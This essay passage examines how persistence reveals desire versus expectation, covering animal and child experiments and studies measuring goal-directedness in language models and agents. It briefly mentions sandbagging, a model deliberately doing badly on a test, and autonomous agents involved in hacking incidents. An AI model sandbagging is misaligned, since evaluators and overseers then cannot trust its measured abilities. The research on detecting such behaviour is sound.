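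Ott and colleagues propose replacing the countdown, at a random moment during the wait, with a new one unrelated to the original offer. In their simulations, this removed the pattern for an agent that ignores sunk costs but not for one whose willingness to wait rises by a second for every second it waits. The test assumes that the new offer makes the agent value the wait afresh. A rat that stayed because it was unusually hungry would still be hungry after the tone changed, so some selection effect could remain. Keeping the exit closed for a randomly chosen time would prevent animals from dropping out before the comparison, although they may not treat time they were forced to wait in the same way as time they chose to wait.

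If Ott and colleagues are right, an animal that has waited 15 seconds for a given flavour probably wants it more than usual. If sunk costs matter, part of its persistence comes from the waiting itself, and an experimenter who used the wait to measure motivation would overestimate how much the animal wanted the food at the start.

### What an experimenter would have to vary

When a forager leaves a patch, an observer learns how low the rate of gain fell before something else seemed better. In the first row of the earlier table, a minute of the forager's time was worth 0.64 units of food. The observer can't tell from this whether the food mattered little or the alternative was very good. The alternative may not be food. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* lists predation risk and competition among the influences on how long animals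 stay, so a bird might leave a rich bush because a hawk is nearby.

Changing one thing at a time can narrow the possibilities. Suppose one forager will move on to another patch of the same food. A second has only one patch and will rest afterwards, with a minute's rest initially worth as much to it as 0.64 units of food. The theorem's reasoning gives these stays in minutes:

| Change | Next activity: another patch | Next activity: rest |
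|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Forager twice as hungry | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| Twice as much food in this patch only | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Journey to other patches takes 20 minutes instead of 5 | 9.7 | 5.7 |

The two foragers look identical before any change. Varying only the food in the current patch wouldn't distinguish them, but varying hunger and travel time would. It would also show whether time in the patch is evidence of appetite. To measure appetite this way, an experimenter would need to give the forager an alternative whose value doesn't change with hunger, and to check that hunger doesn't affect its value.

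Restaurant Row allows a more direct comparison between goals. A rat whose time is worth ρ per second elsewhere on the circuit should accept any delay up to v/ρ for a flavour worth v, ignoring the time it takes to eat. So a rat that accepts delays of up to 24 seconds for one flavour and 12 for another values the first twice as much, whatever ρ is. The experimenter can check this by making the rest of the circuit richer. If ρ doubles, the limits should fall to 12 and 6 seconds, leaving the ratio unchanged. But the limits can't be used to compare how much different rats value food. A rat that valued every flavour twice as much would have the same limits, because its time would also be worth twice as much.

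## People who stop when they expect to fail

The animals in Restaurant Row heard how long each wait would last, and the food always came if they stayed. People often have to wait or work for something that may come late or not at all. Someone who quits because they expect to fail can then look just like someone who never wanted the reward much.

### A second marshmallow

In the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel made famous, an adult leaves a young child alone with one treat and promises a second if the first is still there when the adult comes back. Psychologists have mostly treated waiting time as a measure of self-control, partly because children who waited longer later did better on college admission tests. In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested whether waiting time also depends on how much the child trusts the adult.

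The researchers tested 28 children aged from three and a half to nearly six. Each child's first task was to decorate a paper slip for a cup. An adult offered some worn crayons, or a new set of art supplies if the child would wait, and left the room for two and a half minutes. Later she offered one small sticker, or better ones if the child would wait again. She kept both promises to half the children, but came back to the others empty-handed each time, apologised and suggested using the old crayons or the small sticker. The researchers had made the crayon jar and the sticker packet hard to open, and every child waited both times.

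In the marshmallow test that followed, children who had seen the promises broken waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, compared with 12 minutes and 2 seconds for those who had seen them kept. One of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full 15 minutes, as did nine of the 14 in the second. The averages imply that the children who gave in had waited about two minutes on average if the promises had been broken, and nearly seven if they had been kept.

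Every child was offered the same prize, and random assignment should have made the two groups about equally fond of marshmallows. Comparing the groups can therefore show that doubt about the adult mattered, even though one child's waiting time can't show whether she doubted the adult or just didn't care much about marshmallows.

But broken promises might also shorten the wait by putting children in a bad mood. Kidd and colleagues measured smiling, fidgeting and apparent contentedness in the first 30 seconds of the wait and found no systematic difference, though with 14 children in each group they could have missed a modest one. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* has better evidence. Children in that study waited about 12 minutes in a baseline condition and about 9 minutes after an adult's failed commitments had led to a bad outcome. When the failed commitments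 had led to a good outcome, children waited only about 6.5 minutes. If disappointment were the cause, they should have waited longer after the good outcome than after the bad one.

Kidd and colleagues acknowledge that self-control still matters. Five children gave in even though the adult had kept her word twice. In earlier work, hiding the treats lengthened the average wait by nearly four minutes, which is hard to explain by beliefs about the adult.

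### When waiting makes the end look farther off

A child in this test doesn't know how long the adult will be gone, either. The psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argue that when the length of a wait is uncertain, it can be right to start waiting and then give up, depending on how the possible delays are distributed.

Suppose a reward takes six minutes to arrive on average. In one setting, the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 minutes. In another, the delays have a heavy tail, meaning that most are short but a few are very long. The chance that a wait lasts more than t minutes in this second setting is (6/(6 + t))². Someone who has already waited t minutes there has, on average, another 6 + t minutes to go, so each minute of waiting adds a minute to the expected remaining wait.

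| Minutes waited | Bounded delay: expected minutes left | Bounded delay: chance of reward in next minute | Heavy tail: expected minutes left | Heavy tail: chance of reward in next minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8% | 6 | 27% |
| 6 | 3 | 17% | 12 | 15% |
| 11 | 0.5 | 100% | 17 | 11% |

Suppose the reward is worth seven minutes of a person's time. With the bounded delay, she should start, because the average wait is only six minutes, and she should never quit, because the expected remaining wait only shrinks. With the heavy tail, the reward arrives at a rate of 2/(6 + t) per minute after t minutes. Waiting another moment is worthwhile while 7 × 2/(6 + t) is above 1, so she should quit after eight minutes. About 18% of waits last that long.

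Her expected remaining wait rises above seven minutes well before then, after only one minute. She should still keep waiting, because rare, very long delays account for much of that average, and she can avoid most of such a delay by quitting later.

She wants the reward equally in both settings. In everyday life, people often seem to expect waiting times to be heavy-tailed. When asked about several familiar kinds of wait, they predict that the longer they have already waited, the longer they still have to wait. For example, an adult who promised to be right back and is still away after ten minutes may well have forgotten.

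In *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, McGuire and Kable (2011) tested 40 adults in a New Jersey shopping mall. A yellow light came on, and when it went out the participant received 15 cents. At any moment they could take 1 cent instead and start again two seconds later. They had ten minutes to earn as much as possible. For half the participants, the delays were spread evenly between 0 and 12 seconds. For the other half, a quarter of the delays ended within 0.8 seconds and half within 3.6 seconds, but the longest quarter lasted from about 16 to 90 seconds.

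With the bounded delays, the best policy was never to quit, which would earn about $11.25. With the heavy-tailed delays, a person could earn at least that much by quitting after 1.4 to 3.4 seconds, but would earn only about $6 by never quitting, based on the distribution the experimenters used. Nobody told the participants this, so they had to learn it from the delays they experienced.

Participants learned fairly well how long to wait. McGuire and Kable scored willingness to wait on a scale up to 11 seconds. The median was 9.7 seconds when the delays were bounded and 3.3 seconds when they had a heavy tail, and the gap began to appear within the first minute or so. The prize was 15 cents throughout, so anyone who judged desire by waiting time would have concluded that the first group wanted the money about three times as much.

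Better alternatives make foragers leave a patch sooner, but they don't explain this gap. The best possible earnings were about equal, and the heavy-tail group earned less (a median of $7.29 against $10.69). If anything, its members' time was worth less, which should have made them wait longer. A fuller report, *Decision Makers Calibrate Behavioral Persistence on the Basis of Time-Interval Experience* (2012), also matched the conditions for reward rate and found the same adjustment. *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence* found it in both stressed and unstressed people.

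However, calculation didn't fully explain people's persistence. In the heavy-tail group, once people had waited a second, their median willingness to wait was over seven seconds, at least twice as long as under the best policy. McGuire and Kable suggest that some people may have valued each reward highly, wanted information about the delays, expected from the start that patience would be rewarded, or wanted to look consistent. Only the first of these reasons has much to do with how much people wanted the 15-cent reward.

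### Pride in a hard puzzle

So far the prize has stayed the same while the odds changed. But when people care about succeeding for its own sake, success may be worth more to them when it is less likely. For example, beating a strong chess player is more satisfying than beating a beginner.

The psychologist John Atkinson built this into a formula in *Motivational determinants of risk-taking behavior* (1957). His theory belongs to a family known as expectancy-value theories, in which the pull of an action depends on how likely it is to work and on what success would be worth. For Atkinson the pull towards a task is

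M_s × P × I,

where M_s is the person's lasting motive to achieve, P is their expected probability of success, and I is the incentive, meaning how attractive this particular success would be. He assumed that I = 1 − P, so an almost certain success brings almost no pride. The pull is then M_s × P(1 − P). Its slope with respect to P is M_s(1 − 2P), which is positive below even odds and negative above them, so the task attracts people most when P is one half.

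He added a motive to avoid failure, M_f. Failing has probability 1 − P, and it hurts most when the task looked easy, so he set its incentive at −P. Adding the two parts gives

(M_s − M_f) × P(1 − P).

On this theory, a task with even odds of success is most attractive to people whose motive to achieve is stronger than their fear of failure, and most repellent to people whose fear is stronger. Anxious people still do tasks because they have other reasons, such as wanting to please the experimenter.

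The peak at one half comes entirely from the assumption that incentive falls in a straight line as P rises. If it fell as (1 − P)², the peak would be at one third. If the prize were a fixed sum of money, better odds would always make the task more attractive, as they do in the simple model of when to stop.

Norman Feather tested the theory's consequences for quitting in *The relationship of persistence at a task to expectation of success and achievement related motives* (1961). He first sorted male students using a projective test of achievement motive and a questionnaire on test anxiety. He then gave them a puzzle that required tracing a figure without lifting the pencil or going over any line twice. The puzzle was insoluble, but the students didn't know that. Feather told some that about 70% of students could solve it and others that only about 5% could. They could move on to another puzzle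 whenever they liked.

The table shows why the theory predicts different results for the two kinds of student. It uses the same method of keeping count as the model of when to stop, and gives each student's first impression the weight of ten earlier attempts. The pull is calculated for a student with M_s − M_f = 1.

| Failed attempts | Told 70%: expected success | Told 70%: pull | Told 5%: expected success | Told 5%: pull |
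|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first few failures make the puzzle more interesting to this student if it is supposed to be easy, but each failure makes it less interesting if it is supposed to be very hard. A student with M_s − M_f = −1 is repelled by the puzzle as strongly as the first student is attracted to it. Failing at the "easy" puzzle makes him more eager to get away, while the "hard" one hardly threatens him and becomes less threatening with each failure.

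Feather found this pattern. Students with the stronger motive to achieve persisted longer at the puzzle when they thought it was easy, while those with the stronger fear of failure persisted longer when they thought it was very hard. He had only a few dozen students, so the result is stronger evidence that motive and perceived difficulty interact than that Atkinson's equation is right.

This result makes persistence harder to use as a measure of how much people care. Judged by persistence, the achievement-minded students seem to care more than the anxious ones if the experimenter describes the puzzle as easy, and less if he describes it as hard. It's also unclear which goal the anxious students were pursuing. If they mainly wanted not to look stupid, working for a long time on a "hard" puzzle and leaving an "easy" one both served that goal well enough.

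### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

Some animals don't try, and for a long time the best-known explanation was that they expected to fail. In the 1960s, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 pairings of a tone with a foot shock. The students later put the dogs in a box where they could escape shock by jumping a small hurdle, but most of the dogs never learned to jump it. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts how this accidental finding led to the theory of learned helplessness.

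In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier separated the effect of shocks from the effect of having no control over them. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group had a partner in the first, and its shocks started and stopped with its partner's, whatever it did. A third group got no shocks. Only the second group later failed to learn to escape shocks. In a further experiment, dogs that got escapable shocks before inescapable ones learned to escape normally.

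Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. A dog can learn this by comparing how often the shock stops when it acts with how often it stops when it doesn't. If the shock ends within ten seconds half the time whether or not the dog presses a panel, pressing gains it nothing, however much it hates the shock. It then expects the same in the new box and has no reason to try. If so, the dogs were a clear false negative, because they had a strong goal but expected to fail. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, proposed that uncontrollable shock affects cognition and emotion as well as motivation.

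The theory had trouble explaining some facts, such as why the effect wore off in two or three days if the dog had learned something. After decades of work on the brain, Maier and Seligman wrote in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) that the original theory "got it backwards". They now hold that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that an animal can learn that it has control.

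The evidence comes mainly from rats that receive shocks to the tail, which some can stop by turning a wheel. Baratta and colleagues report that inescapable shock strongly activates serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem, while matching escapable shock does not. Suppressing these cells during the later test prevents the passivity. Activating them with a drug produces passivity even in rats that have had no shocks from which to learn that they are helpless. When a rat has control, its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the raphe response. It does so again during later shocks, which would explain why early experience of control protects an animal.

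Perhaps the passive animal wants to get away and doesn't expect to fail. Serotonin released in another part of the brainstem directly inhibits escape behaviour, which is more like a loss of capability. The drug experiment doesn't rule out that the rat expects to fail, since activating the cells might cause that expectation, but the rat wouldn't have learned it from experience.

A general loss of interest in rewards is a poor explanation too. Baratta and colleagues note that shocked rats show less preference for sugar water and run less on a wheel, whether or not they could stop the shocks. The rats that could stop them lose as much interest in sugar as the others but still learn to escape. According to *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a review of the field, antidepressants can restore active responses in animals made passive by uncontrollable stress. An observer who saw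 such an animal start trying again might wrongly infer that it had learned something new about its chances.

### Telling low expectations from low desire

In the model of when to stop, a pessimist who cares a lot about the goal can quit at the same point as an optimist who cares less. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change either how much the person cares or how likely they think success is while holding the other constant, or find out p, the person's own estimate of the chance of success.

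The marshmallow and waiting experiments changed the odds of getting the prize but kept the prize the same. They show that expectations affect persistence across a group. To find out why one person quit, the experimenter can offer him near-certain success on the same task. If he comes back, low expectations were probably holding him back. If he still declines, he doesn't want the prize enough to do the task, even when he is almost sure of getting it.

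The method requires changing people's chance of getting a reward without changing how much they value it. If Atkinson is right, Feather's pass rates change both, because telling students that a puzzle is hard also makes them prouder to solve it. One remedy is to keep the puzzle and its stated difficulty the same for everyone, and to use a lottery to decide whether those who solve it get a cash prize. Some people would have a 90% chance of payment and others 10%. Both groups would then have the same pride at stake, and only their chance of getting the cash would differ.

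When people's odds of success depend on someone else, a sense of obligation may also affect whether they persist. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* describes a marshmallow test for pairs, in which neither child gets a second treat if either one eats early. The partner, who is working with the experimenters, either promises not to eat his treat or admits that he might. The treats are the same in both conditions, but besides making the second treat seem more likely, a promise could make a child feel that she owes her partner the same restraint.

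The other approach is to measure the belief. Asking is easiest, but an anxious student may say he expects to fail just to have an excuse ready. Offering a bet gives him a reason to be accurate. Suppose a child chooses between two bets, each with a sticker as the prize. She wins the first if the adult comes back with the second marshmallow, which she believes has probability p. She wins the second if a spinner lands on red, which has a known probability q. Let the marshmallow be worth V to her and the sticker b. If she waits either way, choosing the first bet is worth p(V + b) and choosing the second is worth pV + qb. The difference is (p − q)b, so she should choose the first bet whenever p is greater than q. The experimenter can find p by varying q until she switches.

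V has dropped out, and the size of b doesn't matter as long as she wants the sticker. The experimenter can therefore measure her belief without knowing how much she wants the marshmallow. But he has to assume that the sticker is worth the same to her whether or not the marshmallow comes. If it is worth twice as much to her when the marshmallow doesn't come, and she thinks the adult is as likely as not to bring the marshmallow, she will switch when q is p/(2 − p), or one third. The experimenter would then wrongly record her as pessimistic. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and the experimenter can't detect the mistake by offering her more bets with the same sticker.

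Betting that they will solve a puzzle also gives people a new reason to try harder, which may change the probability the bet was meant to measure. Having them bet on whether a stranger will solve it avoids this problem, but that bet measures how hard the puzzle looks, and a student may think it is easy for everyone but himself.

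## Language models stacking blocks

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt a puzzle and then each of its parts with no memory of the earlier tests, which a child can't do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used this to compare what a model achieves on a whole task with what its work on the parts suggests it could achieve. They use the comparison to measure what they call goal-directedness (GD), which is how fully a model uses its capabilities to pursue the goal in its instructions.

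### Measuring a model against itself

The formula is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (capable return − random return).

A return is a score on the task, such as the height of a tower in centimetres. The random return is the average score from choosing at random, and the capable return is the predicted average if the model fully used its measured capabilities. A GD of 1 means the model fully used those capabilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a figure above 1 means the researchers underestimated what it could do. The formula has the same form as the corrected persistence score for bacteria, with the capable return in place of C, the highest share of good moves the cell could achieve.

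In the simplest task, called Information Gathering, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks. The model isn't given the blocks' heights, which are between 5 and 10 centimetres. It can measure a block by typing a command, but the reading is typically off by about 10%. The instructions allow unlimited measurements.

To find the capable return, the researchers gave each model a subtask in which it only had to report the height of one block, and recorded its errors. A simulation then added a randomly chosen one of these errors to the true height of each block in a set, picked the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights, and recorded their true combined height. The capable return is the average over 10,000 rounds.

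Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. The three possible two-block towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm high, so the random return is 16. Suppose the model's final estimates in the subtask are 1.5 cm too high or 1.5 cm too low, equally often. The 6 cm block then looks taller than the 8 cm block only when the model overestimates the 6 cm block and underestimates the 8 cm block, which happens a quarter of the time. The 10 cm block always looks like one of the two tallest. The capable return is therefore 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 16 = 17.5.

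If the model builds the 18 cm tower in half its real attempts and the 16 cm tower in the other half, its actual return is 17 and its GD is 1/1.5, or 0.67. A model that made more errors in the subtask, and so had a capable return of only 17, would get a GD of 1 for building the same towers.

The correction works less well for very weak models. If the capable return were 16.1, luck that added 0.05 cm to the average tower would raise GD by 0.5. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give an extreme case, a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and mainly criticise an earlier one, maximum entropy goal-directedness, but they grant that accounting for capability could in theory deal with the stone. In the formula above, the stone's three returns are all equal, so its GD is zero divided by zero,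 which avoids a false negative but doesn't reveal the craving.

### Four tasks and eight models

In the second task, Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible. The researchers split this into three subtasks: listing possible arrangements, working out the tower heights in a given arrangement, and choosing the best arrangement. The simulation creates as many random arrangements as the model listed, adds the model's errors to their heights, and picks the one that then appears best. It then moves blocks to the wrong tower as often as the model did when choosing.

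Plan and Execute requires the model to build the towers as well. Random actions replace a fifth of the model's own, and a fifth of the updates it receives contain a distracting passage from Wikipedia. An extra subtask measures how well the model builds a given arrangement. The Combined task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. All eight models are now several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to current systems.

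### Fewer measurements in a larger task

Most models fell short of a GD of 1 on at least some tasks, even though five blocks can form only 15 different pairs of towers. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

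GD also differed from performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had GD scores close to 1 because they did about as well as their subtask results predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, which raised their capable return, but they did no better than the others on the full task, so their GD was lower.

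The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But the four scores aren't independent. The same measuring errors are used to calculate two of the capable returns, and the same planning errors are used for three, so a mistake in estimating one capability would shift several scores in the same direction.

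Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, read the results differently in an online post, *GDM paper*. He put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 at over 95% and GPT-4 at over 70%, and concluded that the measure was already mostly saturated, meaning that the best models were too near the top for it to detect much improvement in later ones. He thought it might still help to catch sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Everitt and colleagues couldn't say with certainty that their two best models fell short of full goal-directedness.

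### Rebuilding a fallen tower

The researchers compared GD with two older kinds of persistence test. In one, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Ranking the models by average tower height gave much the same order as GD, except for the Gemini models.

The other test counted measurements in the subtask that asked only for a block's height. Each measurement adds less information than the one before, so the test resembles the progressive ratios used with rats. The median number of measurements ranked the models in much the same order as GD, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers used the median because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measuring command. These loops greatly inflated the models' averages, which would have made them look very persistent.

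This agreement isn't built into the method. A model that measures more often in the subtask should make smaller errors there, which raises its capable return and, if anything, lowers its GD.

The fallen tower is harder to interpret because whether rebuilding makes sense depends on why the tower fell. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested newer models with tools that failed at random 15% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the failed action immediately in 71.8% of cases, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B never did. The researchers attribute the difference to skill at working out why an action failed. A weak model tends to take a chance failure as proof that its idea was wrong. When the tools also changed what they did during the task, most models retried less, since a failure might now mean that the old action no longer worked. A model that doesn't rebuild its tower may therefore expect the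 next one to fall too.

### Do the parts bring out a model's best?

The capable return depends on how hard the model tries in the subtasks. If it measured each block once in both the subtask and the full task, its errors in the two would match and its GD would be about 1, even though it could have measured each block a hundred times. The ceiling for bacteria didn't have this problem.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that the results support this, because otherwise the models would all have scored about 1, or the length of the conversation would explain the drop. But the drop shows only that models try harder, or do better, on the parts than on the whole. They may still not do their best on the parts, in which case the true capable return is higher and GD overstates their goal-directedness.

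To check the effect of conversation length, the researchers gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so a long conversation isn't the main reason for the drop in performance. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

In this check, the model also didn't have to decide what to do next or when to move on. Managing several steps at once is a capability too, and no subtask measures it. Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that the models nearly always had the right general approach, such as measuring first and stacking later, though some needed a nudge to recognize that their first arrangement might not be the best. But a model can have the right approach without being able to work out how accurate its measurements must be for the next step. GPT-4o's trouble with Plan and Execute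 could come from weak pursuit or from having to plan and build in the same task.

### When is it sensible to stop measuring?

A model can take fewer measurements and still do the task well. In one successful run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. Measuring the other two as often would have taken six more steps without improving the result. Everitt and colleagues therefore don't rely on the number of measurements alone, and point out that most models also built worse towers than they could have.

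Even a worse tower can be a sensible result if measuring costs something. Suppose a model has found its tallest block and must choose between an 8 cm block and a 7.5 cm block to go with it. If it averages its readings and picks the block that looks taller, the typical error of 10% gives these results:

| Measurements of each block | Chance of choosing the shorter block | Average height lost (cm) |
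|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 16 | 3% | 0.02 |

Going from one measurement of each block to four takes six more steps and saves about 0.012 cm of height per step. Going from four to sixteen takes 24 more steps and saves about 0.003 cm per step. If each step costs the model as much as losing 0.005 cm of height, it should choose four measurements over sixteen. If height mattered four times as much to it, or each step cost a quarter as much, it should choose sixteen. The number of measurements depends on V/c, as it did for the animals.

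The instructions mention no cost, but training may have created one. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and they compare this to an animal's need to save energy. They argue that it is still worth measuring how motivated a model is to pursue its given goal. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how thoroughly a model will do a job, but a low GD can't show whether the model cares little about the tower or a lot about being brief. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that goals can be finer or coarser also applies here. If the model's goal was to build a fairly tall tower with little effort, it may have pursued that goal fully.

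The models took about the same number of measurements whichever larger task they needed the heights for, which gives some reason to doubt that they were saving effort rationally. In Information Gathering, a model can ignore blocks that are clearly short, but in the Combined task every block's height matters, so a model saving effort rationally would probably have measured more there.

Research also suggests that newer models are poor at deciding when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents using tools to look things up could correctly judge whether new evidence was useful, but rarely used that judgment to decide when to stop. Small Qwen models made 61–71% more calls for no gain when allowed twice as many actions. Success rose for four open models and for Claude Haiku 4.5 when a fixed rule stopped the agents based on their own judgments. *What Effort Level Should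 I Choose?* (2026) reports that models on a higher effort setting spent far more on tasks they had already solved on a lower one, instead of matching their effort to the difficulty.

These studies make it less likely that a model decides when to stop by weighing effort against benefit, although they tested different models from Everitt and colleagues and mostly found too much effort rather than too little. The early stops could instead be a habit from training, in which case they wouldn't show much about how much the tower mattered to the model. An experimenter could check by stating a price for each measurement and a payment for each centimetre of tower, then varying the two separately. If the number of measurements didn't change with either, it would be a poor measure of both effort and desire.

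### Encouraging and discouraging the models

Everitt and colleagues tried to change a model's motivation directly by telling it to "really go for it" or telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first message improved performance and the second worsened it, especially with five blocks. They report that the encouraged model still fell far short of its capable return. But they tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering, and in their main results that model was close to fully goal-directed on the same task, so it is unclear how much it could have improved.

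*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such messages on five models of about the same age or older, using more than 1,300 small tasks such as writing, coding and counting. Another language model graded the answers. Messages that called the task meaningless or futile reliably reduced effort, quality and length, while encouraging messages had mixed effects. The threat of losing money worked better than the promise of a reward in every model except Llama 3.1.

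Comparing a model with itself under different messages holds its abilities constant, which is an advantage over comparing different models. The messages may not have changed motivation, though. One told the model there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less, so a model that wrote a shorter answer may have been doing what the user seemed to want. The same message said the task was probably too difficult, so it could have lowered the model's expectation of success as well as the value of succeeding.

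The models' own ratings didn't cleanly separate desire from ability either. Nahum and colleagues had the models rate their interest, challenge, mastery, fear and sense of value for each task. The ratings fell into a "want" group and an "able" group, but the two groups were strongly correlated (0.66), and both rose with the models' overall rating of their motivation.

### Reading the map inside a model

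A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze may be pursuing its goal with a mistaken idea of where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such ideas inside GPT-OSS-20B. They tested how well the model could find its way across a grid, then examined its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They didn't calculate GD.

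The researchers had planned to include grids that were partly hidden until the model explored them, but dropped these after running ability tests. GPT-OSS-20B did badly on them, doubling back needlessly and heading for known dead ends, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. The researchers couldn't tell whether these failures came from weak ability or weak pursuit of the goal, so they used only grids that the model could see in full.

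On those grids, the share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest size to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open space to 67% in the most maze-like layouts. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's errors therefore rose with the difficulty of the grid, as they would if ability were the limit. A useless key placed on the grid also distracted the model. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards it.

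The researchers then trained a small program, called a probe, to guess from the activations what was in each square. The probe was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. For each step, the researchers worked out the best move on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Someone who watched only the moves would have counted these as failures to pursue the goal, but the decoded map suggests the model was heading for where it thought the goal was.

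That figure probably overstates how many errors the map explains. At least one of the four moves is best on any map, so even an irrelevant map would match some wrong moves by chance. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid in 61% to 87% of cases, depending on grid size, so the probe had often decoded the grid incorrectly. In the most maze-like grids, where the model made the most errors, the map accounted for only 37% of them.

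It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. To test this, the researchers copied in activations from runs in which the model or the goal was somewhere else, to see whether the model would change direction. Copying them at a single layer, which is one stage of the model's processing, changed none of 456 moves, but copying them at every layer always changed the move. So the information that guides the moves seems to be spread across layers. The probe's map came from one layer and may be only a by-product of that information.

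The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B on its low reasoning setting because otherwise it didn't finish thinking about the largest and most complex grids. Some of its wrong turns may therefore reflect limited reasoning rather than its capability or how strongly it pursued the goal.

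## The same long task given to weaker and stronger AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers replace their models every few months, so it would be useful to know whether an agent that gives up easily today has anything in common with a more capable successor. Too much persistence is also a concern, since autonomous agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

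### From never starting to long persistence

OpenAI's own research tasks provide some realistic numbers for the model of when to stop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in March 2026 the company's agents could complete, without human help, 13% of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The estimate for October is 35%.

Suppose an agent takes the success rate at the time as its own chance of success, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 20 earlier attempts. It always values success at 5.

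| Expected chance of success | Cost per attempt | Failures before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (March) | 1 | never starts |
| 35% (October) | 1 | 15 |
| 13% (March) | 0.5 | 6 |
| 35% (October) | 0.5 | 50 |

In the first row, an attempt returns 0.65 on average and costs 1, so the March agent doesn't start. By October the same attempt returns 1.75, and the agent keeps going until it has failed 15 times. The March agent would also start if the cost were halved. At the original cost, the threshold for starting is a 20% chance of success. An agent just above the threshold would stop after a failure or two, but a few months of progress can put an agent well above it.

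The March agent's refusal of the task at a cost of 1 shows only that success was worth less than about 7.7 to it. If success is worth 2, the October agent won't start either, but if it is worth 7.5, the October agent will stop only after 33 failures. So the refusal hardly helps predict what the October agent will do.

Success on long tasks can rise this fast because errors accumulate. If a task has 100 steps and every one must go right, an agent that gets 97.5% of steps right finishes 8% of the time, while one that gets 99% right finishes 37% of the time. This fits the observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

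### How fast the ability to do long tasks has grown

METR, a research group, produces the best-known measure of AI models' ability to complete long tasks. It gives models software tasks that people have also done, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

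Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months.

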